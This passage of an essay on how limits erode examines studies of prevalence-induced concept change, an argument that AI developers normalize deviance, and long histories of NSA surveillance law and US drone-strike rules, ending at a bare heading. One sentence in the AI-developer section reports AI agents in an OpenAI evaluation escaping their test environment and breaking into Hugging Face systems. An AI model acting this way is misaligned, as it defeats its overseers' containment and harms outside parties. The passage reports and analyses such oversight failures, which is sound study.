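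In both sets of experiments, people had a chance to cheat for money, whereas NASA's engineers were trying to get the answer right. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) is closer to the engineers' situation, because its participants simply had to judge one case after another. It reports seven studies, each with 21 to 91 Harvard students. In one, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 research proposals. For half of them, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. These students began to reject more of the ambiguous proposals, such as a plan to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it is a remedy.

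Reviewers who rarely see a violation may thus become stricter, which would protect a limit. For the limit to erode, reviewers would have to become more lenient as violations become more common. Only one of the studies tested for a shift in that direction, with 22 participants. Students who saw blue dots rise from 6% to 50% of the total became less willing to call a bluish-purple dot blue. By analogy, a reviewer who sees more doubtful requests every month might object to fewer of them, but none of these studies tested that with ethical judgments.

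Levari and colleagues measured these effects with a statistical model, which gave coefficients of 5.1 for the ethics board and −8.1 for the increasingly common blue dots. The positive sign means that the first category widened, and the negative sign means that the second narrowed. Both coefficients are about five or more standard errors from zero, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but they do not translate directly into percentages of changed decisions. The effect was also hard to suppress. In another study, students widened their idea of blue even after the researchers told them to be consistent and offered $10 to the five who were most consistent.

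The type of task also matters. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that in most research on visual search, people miss more targets when targets are rare. An auditor who scans thousands of log entries for a few forbidden uses may resemble those searchers more than the ethics board, and would then overlook violations rather than see too many.

Together, the experiments suggest that gradual change can make people more willing to do something wrong, and that people's categories shift with the cases they see. Neither effect always erodes limits. The experiments also lasted about an hour and involved students acting alone, while Vaughan's account covers years of decisions by a large organization, which no laboratory has reproduced.

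### Applying the idea to AI developers

Barkett and colleagues argue that companies developing advanced AI are prone to the same process. They take four mechanisms from research on organizational failures and illustrate them with *Challenger*, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators had long handled minor faults with informal workarounds.

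| Mechanism | In an earlier disaster | At AI developers, according to Barkett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | A slipping launch schedule put the burden of proof on NASA's cautious engineers. | Rivalry between companies, and between the US and China, makes a safety test that could delay a release look like an obstacle. |
| False assurance from prior success | Each safe flight made the next approval easier. | A model passes its tests and causes no catastrophe, so people ask for less proof from the next one. |
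| Structural secrecy | Three Mile Island's operators did not report routine faults, so warnings never reached people who could act on them. | Safety teams' concerns may not reach the people who decide on a release. |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing's own employees did much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. | Companies write, run and enforce the safety policies that are supposed to constrain them. |

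"Structural secrecy" means that information gets lost because a large organization divides its work among many teams and passes reports up through several layers of management, even if no one hides anything.

The comparison is plausible, but the three disasters cannot show how dangerous these mechanisms are. Barkett and colleagues chose them because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and investigators had done so because they were disasters. If 900 of 1,000 organizations had all four mechanisms, and 1% of each group suffered a disaster, there would be nine disasters among the 900 and one among the other 100. Anyone who studied only the disasters would find the mechanisms in nine out of ten, even though the mechanisms had made no difference to the risk. Three disasters picked at random from the ten would all involve the mechanisms 70% of the time.

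Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that their cases show how the dynamics operate, "not how often they end in failure". They also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in every industry it covered, including oil and gas, healthcare and rail. But the review collected studies that applied Vaughan's concept, so it too offers little evidence about organizations where the concept did not fit. A proper test would need companies that worked under similar pressure without a disaster, especially those where someone noticed the drift and stopped it.

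The direct evidence about AI companies is also ambiguous. Barkett and colleagues point to safety researchers who resigned in protest, companies' repeated revisions of their safety policies, and models that behave worse in use than in tests. They concede that all of this also fits organizations learning under difficult conditions. Their most dramatic example is from July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident shows that containment failed, but showing normalization would also require evidence that OpenAI had seen smaller escapes before and come to accept them.

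Deviance is harder to identify in AI companies than it was at NASA. NASA had written requirements for its O-rings, so Vaughan could show when the agency departed from them. Barkett and colleagues emphasize that AI has no mature safety standards, and that whatever the industry does tends to become the standard. The best available baseline is probably each company's own earlier promises, which are dated and can be compared with later versions.

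Barkett and colleagues propose a test of whether companies are learning or normalizing deviance. If companies are learning, their policies should change when new safety information appears. If they are normalizing deviance, the policies should loosen after competitive events, such as a rival's release. The test is useful, but the two explanations will sometimes be hard to separate, because a rival's new model both puts pressure on a company to move faster and gives everyone fresh evidence about how such models behave. Learning can also justify a looser rule, if experience shows that the old one was stricter than necessary.

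Their recommendations are easier to accept than their diagnosis, because the recommendations would be sensible even if the drift were rare. Companies should treat earlier deployments as "precedent rather than proof" and ask for new evidence of safety for each more capable system. Someone outside the team that wants to ship should have the authority to halt a staged release, and each new stage should begin only after someone has shown that it is safe. A rule like that would have required NASA, on the night before the *Challenger* launch, to show that the seals would hold in the cold.

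## Surveillance after 2001: how old words came to permit new collection

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American intelligence agencies more often reinterpreted the written rules on surveillance than waived them, as NASA had done with its O-ring requirement. The main rule, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), required the government, with narrow exceptions, to get an order from a special court before wiretapping anyone inside the United States for foreign intelligence, and to show probable cause that the person was working for a foreign power. By 2006 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had a court order for the records of millions of Americans' phone calls, although the government suspected almost none of the callers of anything.

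### A secret program with one lawyer

Soon after the attacks, CIA director George Tenet asked Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA, whether the agency could do more against terrorism. Hayden said it could do nothing more under its existing authority. When asked what he might do with more authority, he worked out what would be useful and technically feasible, according to the Inspectors General's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009). His answer became the basis of a secret program that President George W. Bush authorized in October 2001. The program allowed the NSA to intercept international calls and emails without a court order if it had a reasonable basis to conclude that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or an affiliate. Later disclosures showed that the program also included collecting phone and internet records in bulk.

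John Yoo, a lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, wrote the first opinion directly defending the program about a month after it began. FISA was written as the only lawful way to conduct this kind of surveillance, but Yoo called it a "safe harbor," meaning that following it was one way for the government to be sure of acting legally. He argued that Congress could restrict the president on national security only by clearly stating that it meant to, and that it had not done so.

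However, FISA has a wartime provision that allows surveillance without a court order for 15 days after Congress declares war. It is hard to read a law with such a provision as leaving the president free to ignore it in wartime. Yoo's opinion did not mention the provision.

Few people could have noticed. Yoo was the only lawyer in that office who knew about the program, and even his supervisor did not. Attorney General John Ashcroft certified the program's legality on the day he learned of it.

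The president had to renew the program about every 45 days, but this was a weaker safeguard than it looks. Each renewal came with an assessment of the terrorist threat, and the people who worked on these called them the "scary memos". The CIA analysts who wrote the first ones did not know what they were for. The CIA director's chief of staff added a closing paragraph, which a White House official had originally supplied, stating that terrorists could and would attack the country again. No director ever refused to sign. Staff understood that the program was likely to continue as long as they identified a threat. Nobody doubted that al-Qaeda was dangerous, but that was little evidence of whether the program was helping.

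The NSA seems to have been careful to stay within the president's authorization. Hayden told the staff that they would do exactly what it allowed and "not one photon or electron more", and the agency's inspector general found no evidence of intentional misuse. Intelligence officials also had a real complaint about FISA, which they considered too slow for the threat and technologically outdated. But the administration could have asked Congress to change the law. Instead, it told a few members about the program in secret. Hayden recalled that nobody at these briefings ever suggested stopping the program.

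### The confrontation of March 2004

After Yoo left in 2003, two other lawyers, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith, reviewed his opinions and noticed that they left out the wartime provision. They also concluded that Yoo had inaccurately described some of what the NSA was doing, so his opinions could not have approved it. They tried arguing instead that Congress had exempted the program from FISA when it authorized military force after the attacks, but thought this would cover only part of the program.

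On March 6, 2004, five days before the current authorization expired, Justice Department officials told the White House that certain activities should stop. Attorney General John Ashcroft was in the hospital with severe pancreatitis, so the decision fell to his deputy, James Comey. White House counsel Alberto Gonzales proposed a "30-day bridge" until Ashcroft recovered. Comey later told the Inspectors General that Vice President Dick Cheney had warned him he would be risking "thousands" of lives.

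Comey objected to parts of the program, but Cheney, in his warning, weighed those objections against the value of the whole program. The hospital managers in the earlier example faced the same kind of choice, when refusing one use of their software put all its other uses at risk. The White House itself created Comey's choice by declining to modify the program.

On the evening of March 10, Gonzales and the president's chief of staff went to Ashcroft's hospital room to ask for his approval, but Ashcroft refused. Bush renewed the program the next day with Gonzales's certification in place of the Justice Department's. According to documents the government released in 2015, the new order also said that the NSA "acquired" an internet record only when somebody searched for and retrieved it. Under that definition, the NSA could store records without having acquired them.

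Comey, FBI director Robert Mueller and others prepared to resign, and Bush agreed to change the program. The limit held for the moment because two newcomers had no earlier approval of their own to defend, and because senior officials were willing to resign.

### From the president's order to the court's

The NSA stopped collecting internet records in bulk that spring, but resumed in July 2004 with permission from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which FISA had created. These records were *metadata*, such as who emailed whom and when, without the text of the messages. The government relied on a part of FISA written for pen registers, devices that record the numbers dialed from a phone line. That part required the information to be relevant to an investigation. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, the only member of the court at the time who knew about the president's program, accepted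 that a whole stream of internet records could meet this test.

The government made a similar argument about phone records in May 2006, and the court accepted it, according to a 2020 report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programs. In January 2007 the court began authorizing the interception of calls and emails, and the president's program ended.

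Court supervision added rules that the president's orders had lacked and judges who could enforce them, but the NSA kept collecting much the same records. The government now justified the program by its interpretation of the law, instead of claiming, as it had at first, that the president could override the law.

### How every phone record became "relevant"

The phone program used Section 215 of the USA Patriot Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks. Section 215 let the FBI seek a court order for business records if there were reasonable grounds to believe they were relevant to an authorized terrorism investigation. An obvious use would be getting a hotel's guest list after a suspect stayed there.

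The government based its argument for collecting all of the country's phone records on the FBI's open investigations into al-Qaeda and similar groups. It argued that the records included calls between known terrorists and unidentified associates, that the NSA could not tell in advance which calls those were, and that the agency's software could find them only by searching a complete set of records going back several years. The government concluded that the complete set was relevant to the investigations, even though nearly every record in it concerned people with no connection to terrorism.

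The government's broad reading of "relevant" had some basis in ordinary lawsuits, where courts sometimes let one side demand a large collection of documents because the useful ones are scattered through it. But such a demand is limited to one company's files in one dispute. The government's argument had no obvious stopping point, since it could also apply to records from banks, pharmacies and buses, which terrorists use too. The oversight board later objected that it made the word "relevant" almost limitless.

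The meaning of "relevant" had also come to depend on the NSA's equipment. The whole country's phone records were useful to an investigation only because computers could now trace connections through them. On this reading, every improvement in data analysis makes more records relevant, so the limit loosens even though its text stays the same. This combines two of Mahoney and Thelen's types of change, the reinterpretation of a rule and its neglect as conditions change.

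The resulting order covered "nearly all call detail records" of certain companies, in the board's words (quoted in Intelligence Community News, *Privacy Board releases its 234-page report, with a dozen specific recommendations*). The NSA kept the records for five years. Before searching them, analysts needed a reasonable suspicion that the phone number they started from was linked to terrorism. The agency used fewer than 300 such numbers in 2012.

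Analysts could follow calls through three steps from a starting number. If every phone had 75 contacts that no other phone shared, that number would lead to 75 phones at the first step, 5,625 at the second and 421,875 at the third.

The NSA did not always follow the rule requiring suspicion. In early 2009 the government told the court that the agency had been checking new records every day against an alert list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had met that standard. For several months afterward, the court required the NSA to get its approval for searches. The judges enforced the program's conditions but did not reconsider whether the law allowed the program.

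### How a secret reading turns into precedent

The court consists of 11 federal judges whom the chief justice selects from ordinary courts. They decide on surveillance applications after hearing only from the government. This is normal for a single wiretap, since a judge can't invite the suspect to object, and ordinary search warrants are handled the same way. But a warrant usually raises a question of fact about one person. In 2004 and 2006 the judges had to decide what a law meant for everybody, and no lawyer was there to argue for a narrower meaning.

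One judge's order does not strictly bind the others, but the 2006 application could cite the 2004 decision, and each later application could cite those before it. The phone order came up for renewal about every ninety days, according to the board's summary in *PCLOB on NSA metadata collection* (2014). By the summer of 2013, the administration could tell the public that 14 judges had approved the program on 34 occasions.

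Those approvals were much weaker evidence than 34 independent judgments would have been. A judge who refused the tenth application would have halted a program that nine earlier orders had allowed and that officials described as vital. NASA's engineers had come to accept seal erosion in much the same way. No judge fully explained in writing why Section 215 permitted the program until late August 2013, almost three months after the press published an order leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The phone companies had the right to challenge the orders, but none had done so.

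Congress renewed Section 215 in 2010 and 2011 without changing the relevant words. Courts often presume that lawmakers who reenact a law accept how judges have interpreted it, so the government argued that Congress had endorsed the phone program. The board rejected this argument, saying that applying the presumption here "would undermine the public's ability to know what the law is" (quoted in Techdirt, 2014). Voters could not hold anyone responsible for approving a secret interpretation, and the members of Congress who knew about it could not debate it in public.

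A secret reading of the law does not pass every test for deliberate revision, despite all those signatures. The court had authority to interpret the law, and the government gave the judges reasons, but nobody told the people whose records the NSA was collecting that the interpretation had changed.

### What the phone program achieved

Once the program was public, officials defended it as essential. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, later argued in *Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act and Metadata Collection* that the country had become better at foiling attacks, mostly because of intelligence capabilities that included the phone program. In 2013 NSA officials linked the agency's surveillance to the disruption of 54 terrorist plots, but they soon conceded that at most one or two of these had depended on phone records.

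The oversight board published its own review in January 2014, after examining classified material and interviewing officials. Washington Examiner's *A watchdog agency couldn’t find one instance where NSA phone spying* reports that the board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had "made a concrete difference" to the outcome. In seven years the program had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver whom a jury convicted of sending money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. Moalin was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. A federal appeals court that reviewed the classified record ruled in 2020 that the phone program had been illegal, and added that official statements about its importance to the Moalin case did not match that record.

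The board's majority of three concluded that Section 215 did not authorize the program and that the government should end it. Two members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, dissented on both points. They considered the government's reading reasonable. They also thought counting foiled plots was too narrow a test, because phone records could help investigators rule out an American connection to a plot abroad or decide quickly which leads to follow.

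That objection has some force, because a tool can save time without ever being decisive. But officials had defended the program by saying that the country could not safely do without it, and saving investigators some time would not justify collecting everyone's records.

The president's original program had a similar problem. According to a passage in the 2009 report that Speaker Pelosi's office highlighted, most intelligence officials interviewed "had difficulty citing specific instances" in which the program had contributed to a success.

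In May 2015 the first federal appeals court to rule on the phone program rejected the government's reading, calling such an expansive idea of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted". In this case, lawyers for both sides had argued the question in public. Congress passed the USA Freedom Act a few weeks later. It banned bulk collection under Section 215, left the records with the phone companies, and let the NSA request records within two steps of a number a judge had approved. The bulk program ended that November.

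Even the smaller replacement did not last. In 2018 the NSA deleted three years of records because companies had sent it some that it had no right to receive. It stopped using the system in early 2019, and the legal authority expired in March 2020. The board's 2020 report found that the replacement had cost about $100 million and had given the FBI new information twice.

The NSA could therefore give up both programs with little apparent loss. This shows that years of renewals, each supported by officials who called the program vital, had not tested whether the agency depended on it. Phone records may still have been useful in 2001, when fewer people communicated through internet apps.

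### Section 702 and the meaning of "target"

In 2008, Congress gave the interception of calls and emails a new legal basis, Section 702 of FISA. It lets the government order American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person. Once a year, the FISA court approves certifications, which set out general procedures and categories of intelligence. Agency staff then choose individual targets and enter their email addresses or phone numbers. A target must be likely to have or communicate foreign intelligence, but need not be suspected of wrongdoing.

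The government had 349,823 such targets in 2025, up from 268,590 two years earlier, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). Only 606 people or groups were targets of the individual court orders that FISA normally requires.

Unlike the phone program, Section 702 was a deliberate revision, passed as a public law after open debate. Congress also acted openly in 2024 when it expanded the definition of foreign intelligence to include information about international trafficking in fentanyl and other drugs. The court hears mainly from the government, but it rejected the first application under this provision in February 2025 because the rules for handling Americans' information were not strict enough. It approved an amended version seven weeks later, in April.

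By law, the government may not target Americans, but when it collects a foreigner's messages, it also collects those exchanged with people in the United States. The government calls this *incidental collection*. Analysts can then search the stored messages using an American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant.

Whether these searches respect the limit depends on what "target" means. The government argues that a search gathers nothing new because the agency already lawfully holds the messages. On that view, targeting happens when the NSA selects a foreigner, and the rule against targeting Americans doesn't apply to later searches. Critics answer that an FBI agent who types in an American's name is looking for that American's messages, which would normally require a warrant. In a decision unsealed in January 2025, a federal judge in New York agreed that such searches generally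 need one. As with the phone records, the government's reading had fared better in the secret court than it did when a defendant's lawyers could contest it.

### Counting the searches

Nobody outside the government knew how often the FBI searched Americans' electronic data until the government published its first count in 2022. Nextgov's *FBI Ran Over 3 Million Searches on Americans' Electronic Data* (2022) reported just under 3.4 million searches for 2021, and HotHardware's *US National Intelligence Transparency Report Details Alarming Rise In Warrantless Data Searches* gave 1.3 million for 2020.

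These numbers were hard to interpret. *FBI Warrantless Searches of US Persons under FISA Over Reported* (2022) explains that the FBI had counted every search, including repeats of the same term, whereas other agencies counted each term once. The FBI also runs searches in batches, and if one search in a batch of 50 concerns an American, it counts all 50. Senator Ron Wyden, a longtime critic of the program, called the total "either highly alarming or entirely meaningless", according to The Record (2022). The FBI later switched to counting each term once, and The Record gives a recalculated figure for 2021.

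| Year | FBI searches for Americans | Counting method |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 1.3 million | Every search, including repeats |
| 2021 | Just under 3.4 million | Every search, including repeats |
| 2021, recalculated | 2,964,643 | Each search term once |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Each search term once |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Each search term once |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Each search term once |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Each search term once |

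Removing duplicates lowered the 2021 count by about 13%, and the following year's count, made by the same method, was 96% lower still. Most of the fall therefore did not come from the change in counting. However, 2021 was an unusual year because about 1.9 million of its searches related to foreign attempts to hack American infrastructure, so using it as the baseline exaggerates the fall. The fall from 2022 to 2025 is a fairer measure, and it was still 94%.

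Pressure to change had come partly from misuse. FBI staff had used the database to search for information on people connected with the 2020 George Floyd protests and the January 6 attack on the Capitol, and on a member of the House Intelligence Committee. The FBI responded by changing its rules and software. Agents had often searched Section 702 data unintentionally because the system included it automatically. Now they must choose to include it, write a justification, and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. The Justice Department audits every search for information on an American. Congress wrote these measures into law in 2024 and banned most searches meant only to find evidence of a crime.

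A government fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), gives a compliance rate of 98.9% for the searches reviewed. If that rate applies to all 7,413 searches in 2025, about 80 broke the rules. The number must have been far higher when there were millions of searches each year.

Norm erosion can evidently be reversed, in this case without the agency giving up the capability. The FBI cut its searches by more than nine tenths and kept its database. Much of the earlier searching seems to have come from habit and a default setting, and the bureau did not depend on it for essential work.

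The reversal is incomplete. FBI searches rose by 34% in 2025, which ODNI describes as a slight increase. Searches for evidence that prosecutors may have to disclose in court, one of the exceptions to the 2024 ban, rose from 113 to 1,081, although such searches can help defendants and their number depends on which cases are under way. The NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center are counted separately from the FBI, and the number of search terms for Americans that they approved or used more than doubled, from 3,755 in 2023 to 7,724 in 2025.

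### The 2026 lapse

Section 702 has always had an expiry date. The 2024 law extended it for two years, and in April 2026 Congress passed two short extensions while members argued about requiring warrants. A three-year renewal with moderate reforms looked possible until early June. President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports that Democrats who normally supported the program refused to renew it under Pulte, and Section 702 expired on June 12.

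Collection continued because a transition clause in the 2008 law keeps any order in force when Section 702 ends valid until the order's own expiry date, which is known as *grandfathering*. The court had reportedly approved new one-year certifications in March 2026. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that companies must therefore keep handing over messages and that they remain protected from lawsuits. A company that refuses risks a fine of $250,000 a day. The court had already held in 2008 that orders under an earlier, temporary law survived that law's expiry.

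As a result, the legal deadline was June 12, but the practical one is March 17, 2027. This spares the agencies a sudden interruption, but it makes the deadline a weaker test of the program, because Congress could let the law lapse without finding out what the country would lose. If nothing replaces Section 702 by March, the government will generally need an individual order for each target, which would be unworkable for anything close to 349,823 people.

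A week before the lapse, Republican senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, both committee chairs, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies identify what they might lose and, if necessary, draft an executive order authorizing surveillance to make up for it. Depending on its terms, such an order could revive the question from 2001 of whether a president can authorize surveillance that Congress has not authorized.

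The government's case for renewing Section 702 is stronger than its case for the phone program was. The government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702. According to the fact sheet, the program accounts for 95% of the FBI's technical reporting on cyber threats and 53% of that on China. The oversight board, which had found little value in the phone records, concluded later in 2014 that Section 702 had helped to uncover and disrupt specific terrorist plots.

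Critics mostly accept that the collection is useful, but they reply that a warrant requirement would apply only to searches for Americans, and that figures about the whole program do not show what those searches contribute. In 2025 only 28% of the FBI's searches for Americans returned any Section 702 data. Supporters of the current rules point out that an empty result can clear someone, and that some searches are for victims of foreign hackers, whom the FBI may need to warn quickly. At least 786 searches in 2025 were mainly to protect the person concerned. An exception for victims could cover those, but at least 3,934 searches were for targets or subjects of FBI investigations. The case for involving a judge is strongest for these searches, because the government might prosecute those people.

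The two sides also disagree about the risk of waiting. Glenn Gerstell, the NSA's former top lawyer, told Michigan Public that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk" but that it was irresponsible to accept any avoidable risk. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, thinks the danger is limited and wants Congress to use the time for reform.

Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, which gave supporters of Section 702 a reason to seek its renewal quickly. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a supporter of Section 702, predicted "a very different 702" if the decision waited until 2027. One Republican plan was to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment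 Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that Wyden, who opposes renewal without major reforms, said real change had never felt so close.

On November 12 a coalition of 27 groups asked congressional leaders to keep Section 702 out of the defense bill, according to Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026). A renewal through that bill would be public and lawful, not another secret reading of the law. But members who oppose warrantless searches would have to vote against the whole defense budget to show their opposition. As with the renewals of Section 215, the votes would be poor evidence of whether Congress had accepted the practice.

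*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on December 4, gives the bill's status up to November 18, when negotiators had not yet settled the matter. The court's March order, which sets out what the agencies may do until the certifications expire, was still secret.

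## Drone strike policy: how exceptions and discretion widened the rule

No judge has to approve a US government decision to kill a suspected terrorist abroad, whereas the NSA needed a judge's order, though a secret one, to collect the country's phone records. Presidents write the rules for these killings themselves, and have loosened and tightened them several times since 2001. Every president since then has kept the practice, although American officials had publicly condemned it two months before the September 11 attacks.

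### The assassination ban

In the mid-1970s the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry, investigated American plots to kill foreign leaders and wanted Congress to outlaw assassination. Instead, President Gerald Ford banned it by executive order in February 1976, without defining "assassination". A president can revoke or amend an executive order without telling the public.

According to *Killing Norms Softly* (Banka and Quinn, 2018), US officials treated the ban on assassination as a serious constraint for 25 years. In the 1980s, Ronald Reagan secretly approved a plan to use Lebanese teams against militants who had bombed American facilities, but his administration dropped it after a prospective contractor set off a car bomb that killed 80 people. In 1998, after al-Qaeda bombed two US embassies, Bill Clinton authorized the CIA to capture Osama bin Laden and to kill him only if he resisted. Two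 senior CIA officers later said they would have opposed a plain assassination, and one of them would have refused the order.

American diplomats held Israel to the same standard. When Israel decided in July 2001 to continue its targeted killings of Palestinians, a State Department spokesman said "We think this policy is not right", as Al Bawaba's *US Reiterates Opposition to 'Targeted Killings' by Israel* (2001) reports. The US ambassador called them "extrajudicial killings".

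Trenta (2021), in *Death by Reinterpretation*, disputes this baseline, arguing that Reagan's officials, led by CIA director William Casey, had already greatly weakened the ban by narrowing what counted as assassination. Both accounts can be right, since Trenta focuses on how officials reinterpreted the ban and Banka and Quinn on how it constrained them. But officials probably held back partly because they lacked a workable method. Banka and Quinn note that doubts about whether the Lebanese plan would succeed weighed heavily in Reagan's decision. In 1999 a CIA surveillance drone spotted bin Laden in Afghanistan, but the Pentagon needed five hours to prepare a missile strike and he got away. The hardest test of the ban came only once officials could kill someone remotely at short notice.

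### A secret exception becomes public

Shortly after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorized the CIA to kill al-Qaeda members. The agency drew up a list of about two dozen leaders and obtained authority to add names without asking the president again. In November 2002, a drone strike killed an al-Qaeda leader and five other people in Yemen, far from any conventional battlefield.

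Bush did not repeal the assassination ban, but officials reasoned that killing an enemy in wartime or in self-defense was not assassination. The argument has some merit, since soldiers may lawfully shoot an enemy commander, but it exempted a whole category of killing from the ban. Robert Grenier, who had led the CIA's counterterrorism work, later acknowledged that the government now justified killings as self-defense that "before 9/11 we would have said were assassination". An anonymous official called the self-defense exemption "a legal fabrication to save face".

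Banka and Quinn use the term *quasi-secrecy* for the way Americans learned of the change. The government first permits a forbidden act in secret. Journalists report it, but officials refuse to confirm anything. Officials then leak favorable details while the program stays classified. If no strong opposition has formed by then, they acknowledge and defend the practice without disclosing everything.

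The US government acknowledged its drone program gradually. President Barack Obama's first press secretary had instructions not to acknowledge that it existed. Leon Panetta, who ran the CIA, said he could not discuss covert operations but praised their precision. The White House did not plainly admit to the strikes until April 2012. It published its first casualty figures in July 2016, to little reaction. Banka and Quinn suggest that people who had heard about drones for years assumed that someone had settled the legal questions long ago.

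In a 2012 poll, 83% of respondents supported Obama's policy. Years of secrecy had not prevented public acceptance, but the poll is not evidence that secrecy produced it. Americans might have approved just as readily if Bush had announced the policy in 2001, especially since the strikes put no American pilots at risk. Banka and Quinn claim only that quasi-secrecy worked in this case, not that either president planned it or that it would work every time.

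### From names to patterns of behavior

Adding a named person to a target list at least requires evidence about that person. In a *signature strike*, the CIA or the military attacks people because their behavior resembles that of militants, without confirming who they are. Such attacks may have made up most strikes, according to ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen*.

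Bush lowered the threshold for strikes in Pakistan in the summer of 2008. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes* quotes a Bush official on the new standard: "If it seemed reasonable, you could hit it." Obama inherited this authority and at first did not realize that he had approved signature strikes. The CIA's deputy director told him that the agency could see many "military-age males" associated with terrorist activity but did not necessarily know who they were. Obama was uneasy, and the White House restricted the power to order such strikes to the CIA's director, or the deputy if the director was unavailable. But Newsweek reports that by December 2009 Obama had authorized more drone strikes than Bush had in eight years.

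The method spread to Yemen in 2012, reportedly under stricter conditions. Officials said they needed a clear sign of an al-Qaeda leader's presence or of a plot against Americans. Yemen's government rejected a further request to target groups of suspected fighters, according to Common Dreams (2012). One US official described the difficulty: "Every Yemeni is armed."

Signature strikes targeted people whose names the drone operators didn't know. Soldiers in an ordinary war also shoot at enemies they can't name, but a front line or a uniform helps them recognize those enemies. Drone operators in rural Pakistan had neither, though officials said that signature strikes drew on days of surveillance. Signature strikes also fitted poorly with the public defense of the program. When John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, acknowledged the drone strikes in 2012, he described them as attacks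 on "specific al-Qaida terrorists".

The meaning of "imminent" widened too, much as that of "relevant" had in surveillance law. A country may use force in self-defense against an imminent attack, which most people would take to mean an attack about to happen. Brennan argued in 2011 for a "more flexible understanding", because terrorists give few of the warning signs that armies do. A Justice Department memo then concluded that a threat could be imminent without clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future.

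On this reading, a person's role in a group can make the threat imminent every day for years. The reasoning is understandable, since a government that waits to learn the date and place of an attack may learn them too late. Michael Hayden, who led the CIA under Bush, said that no government agreed with the American legal rationale "except for Afghanistan and maybe Israel".

### The rules of 2013, 2017 and 2022

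Obama tried to limit the program in the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013). Donald Trump replaced them with the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017). Joe Biden suspended Trump's rules on his first day in office, as ABC 17 News reports, and approved his own in October 2022. The government released the text the following June as the White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* (2023). All three texts have redactions.

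| | Obama, 2013 | Trump, 2017 | Biden, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who approves** | The president approves a plan. An agency head may then approve a named target if the relevant department heads all agree and the president knows. | The president approves broad "operating principles" for each new group. These can delegate decisions on individual strikes. | The president approves a plan for each country and every named target. |
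| **Whose threat counts** | The target must pose a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans. | The target's group must be fighting the United States or pose such a threat. | Officials assess whether the group poses such a threat. Redactions obscure the test for the individual. |
| **Certainty about the target** | Near certainty that the target is present | Redacted, but reportedly "reasonable certainty" | Near certainty that the target belongs to an approved group |
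| **Certainty about civilians** | Near certainty that none will be hurt | Near certainty that none will be hurt | Near certainty that none will be hurt |
| **Capture** | Must be unfeasible | "Generally preferred" | Must be unfeasible |
| **Where the rules apply** | Outside the United States and "areas of active hostilities" | Anywhere abroad | Outside areas of active hostilities |
| **Exceptions** | The president may approve departures for fleeting opportunities and "extraordinary cases". | A plan may include departures, and the president may authorize action "inconsistent with this guidance". | The president may approve departures case by case or in advance. Self-defense strikes are exempt. |

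The reported figure of "reasonable certainty" comes from press accounts relayed in Human Rights Watch's *US: New Drone Rules Increase Risks for Civilians* (2017).

Trump's most important change was to apply the threat test to groups rather than individuals. If the CIA wanted to kill a driver for an al-Qaeda branch, Obama's rules required officials to conclude that the driver himself posed a continuing, imminent threat. Under Trump's rules, it was enough that the branch was at war with the United States, the driver was a lawful target, and killing him was "reasonably necessary" as part of a broader campaign. According to Gulf News' *Trump's secret rules for drone strikes outside war zones disclosed*, commanders in the field could make that decision within the approved principles.

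The standard for avoiding civilian harm stayed the same on paper, but the released texts do not specify how much certainty "near certainty" requires. Human Rights Watch's field research found that American forces did not always appear to meet the standard even under Obama. Trump's rules also let commanders get an exception written into a plan before they had a particular target in mind.

Biden's rules allowed a similar exception. The released text requires a "variance" for a strike on anyone other than an approved individual, but the president may grant variances in advance as part of a country plan, so signature strikes remained possible. When the press first described the rules in 2022, Just Security's *Assessing Biden’s New Policy Framework for Counterterrorism Direct Action* had concluded that such strikes were over, since the president now had to approve each name.

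### How exceptions moved the rule

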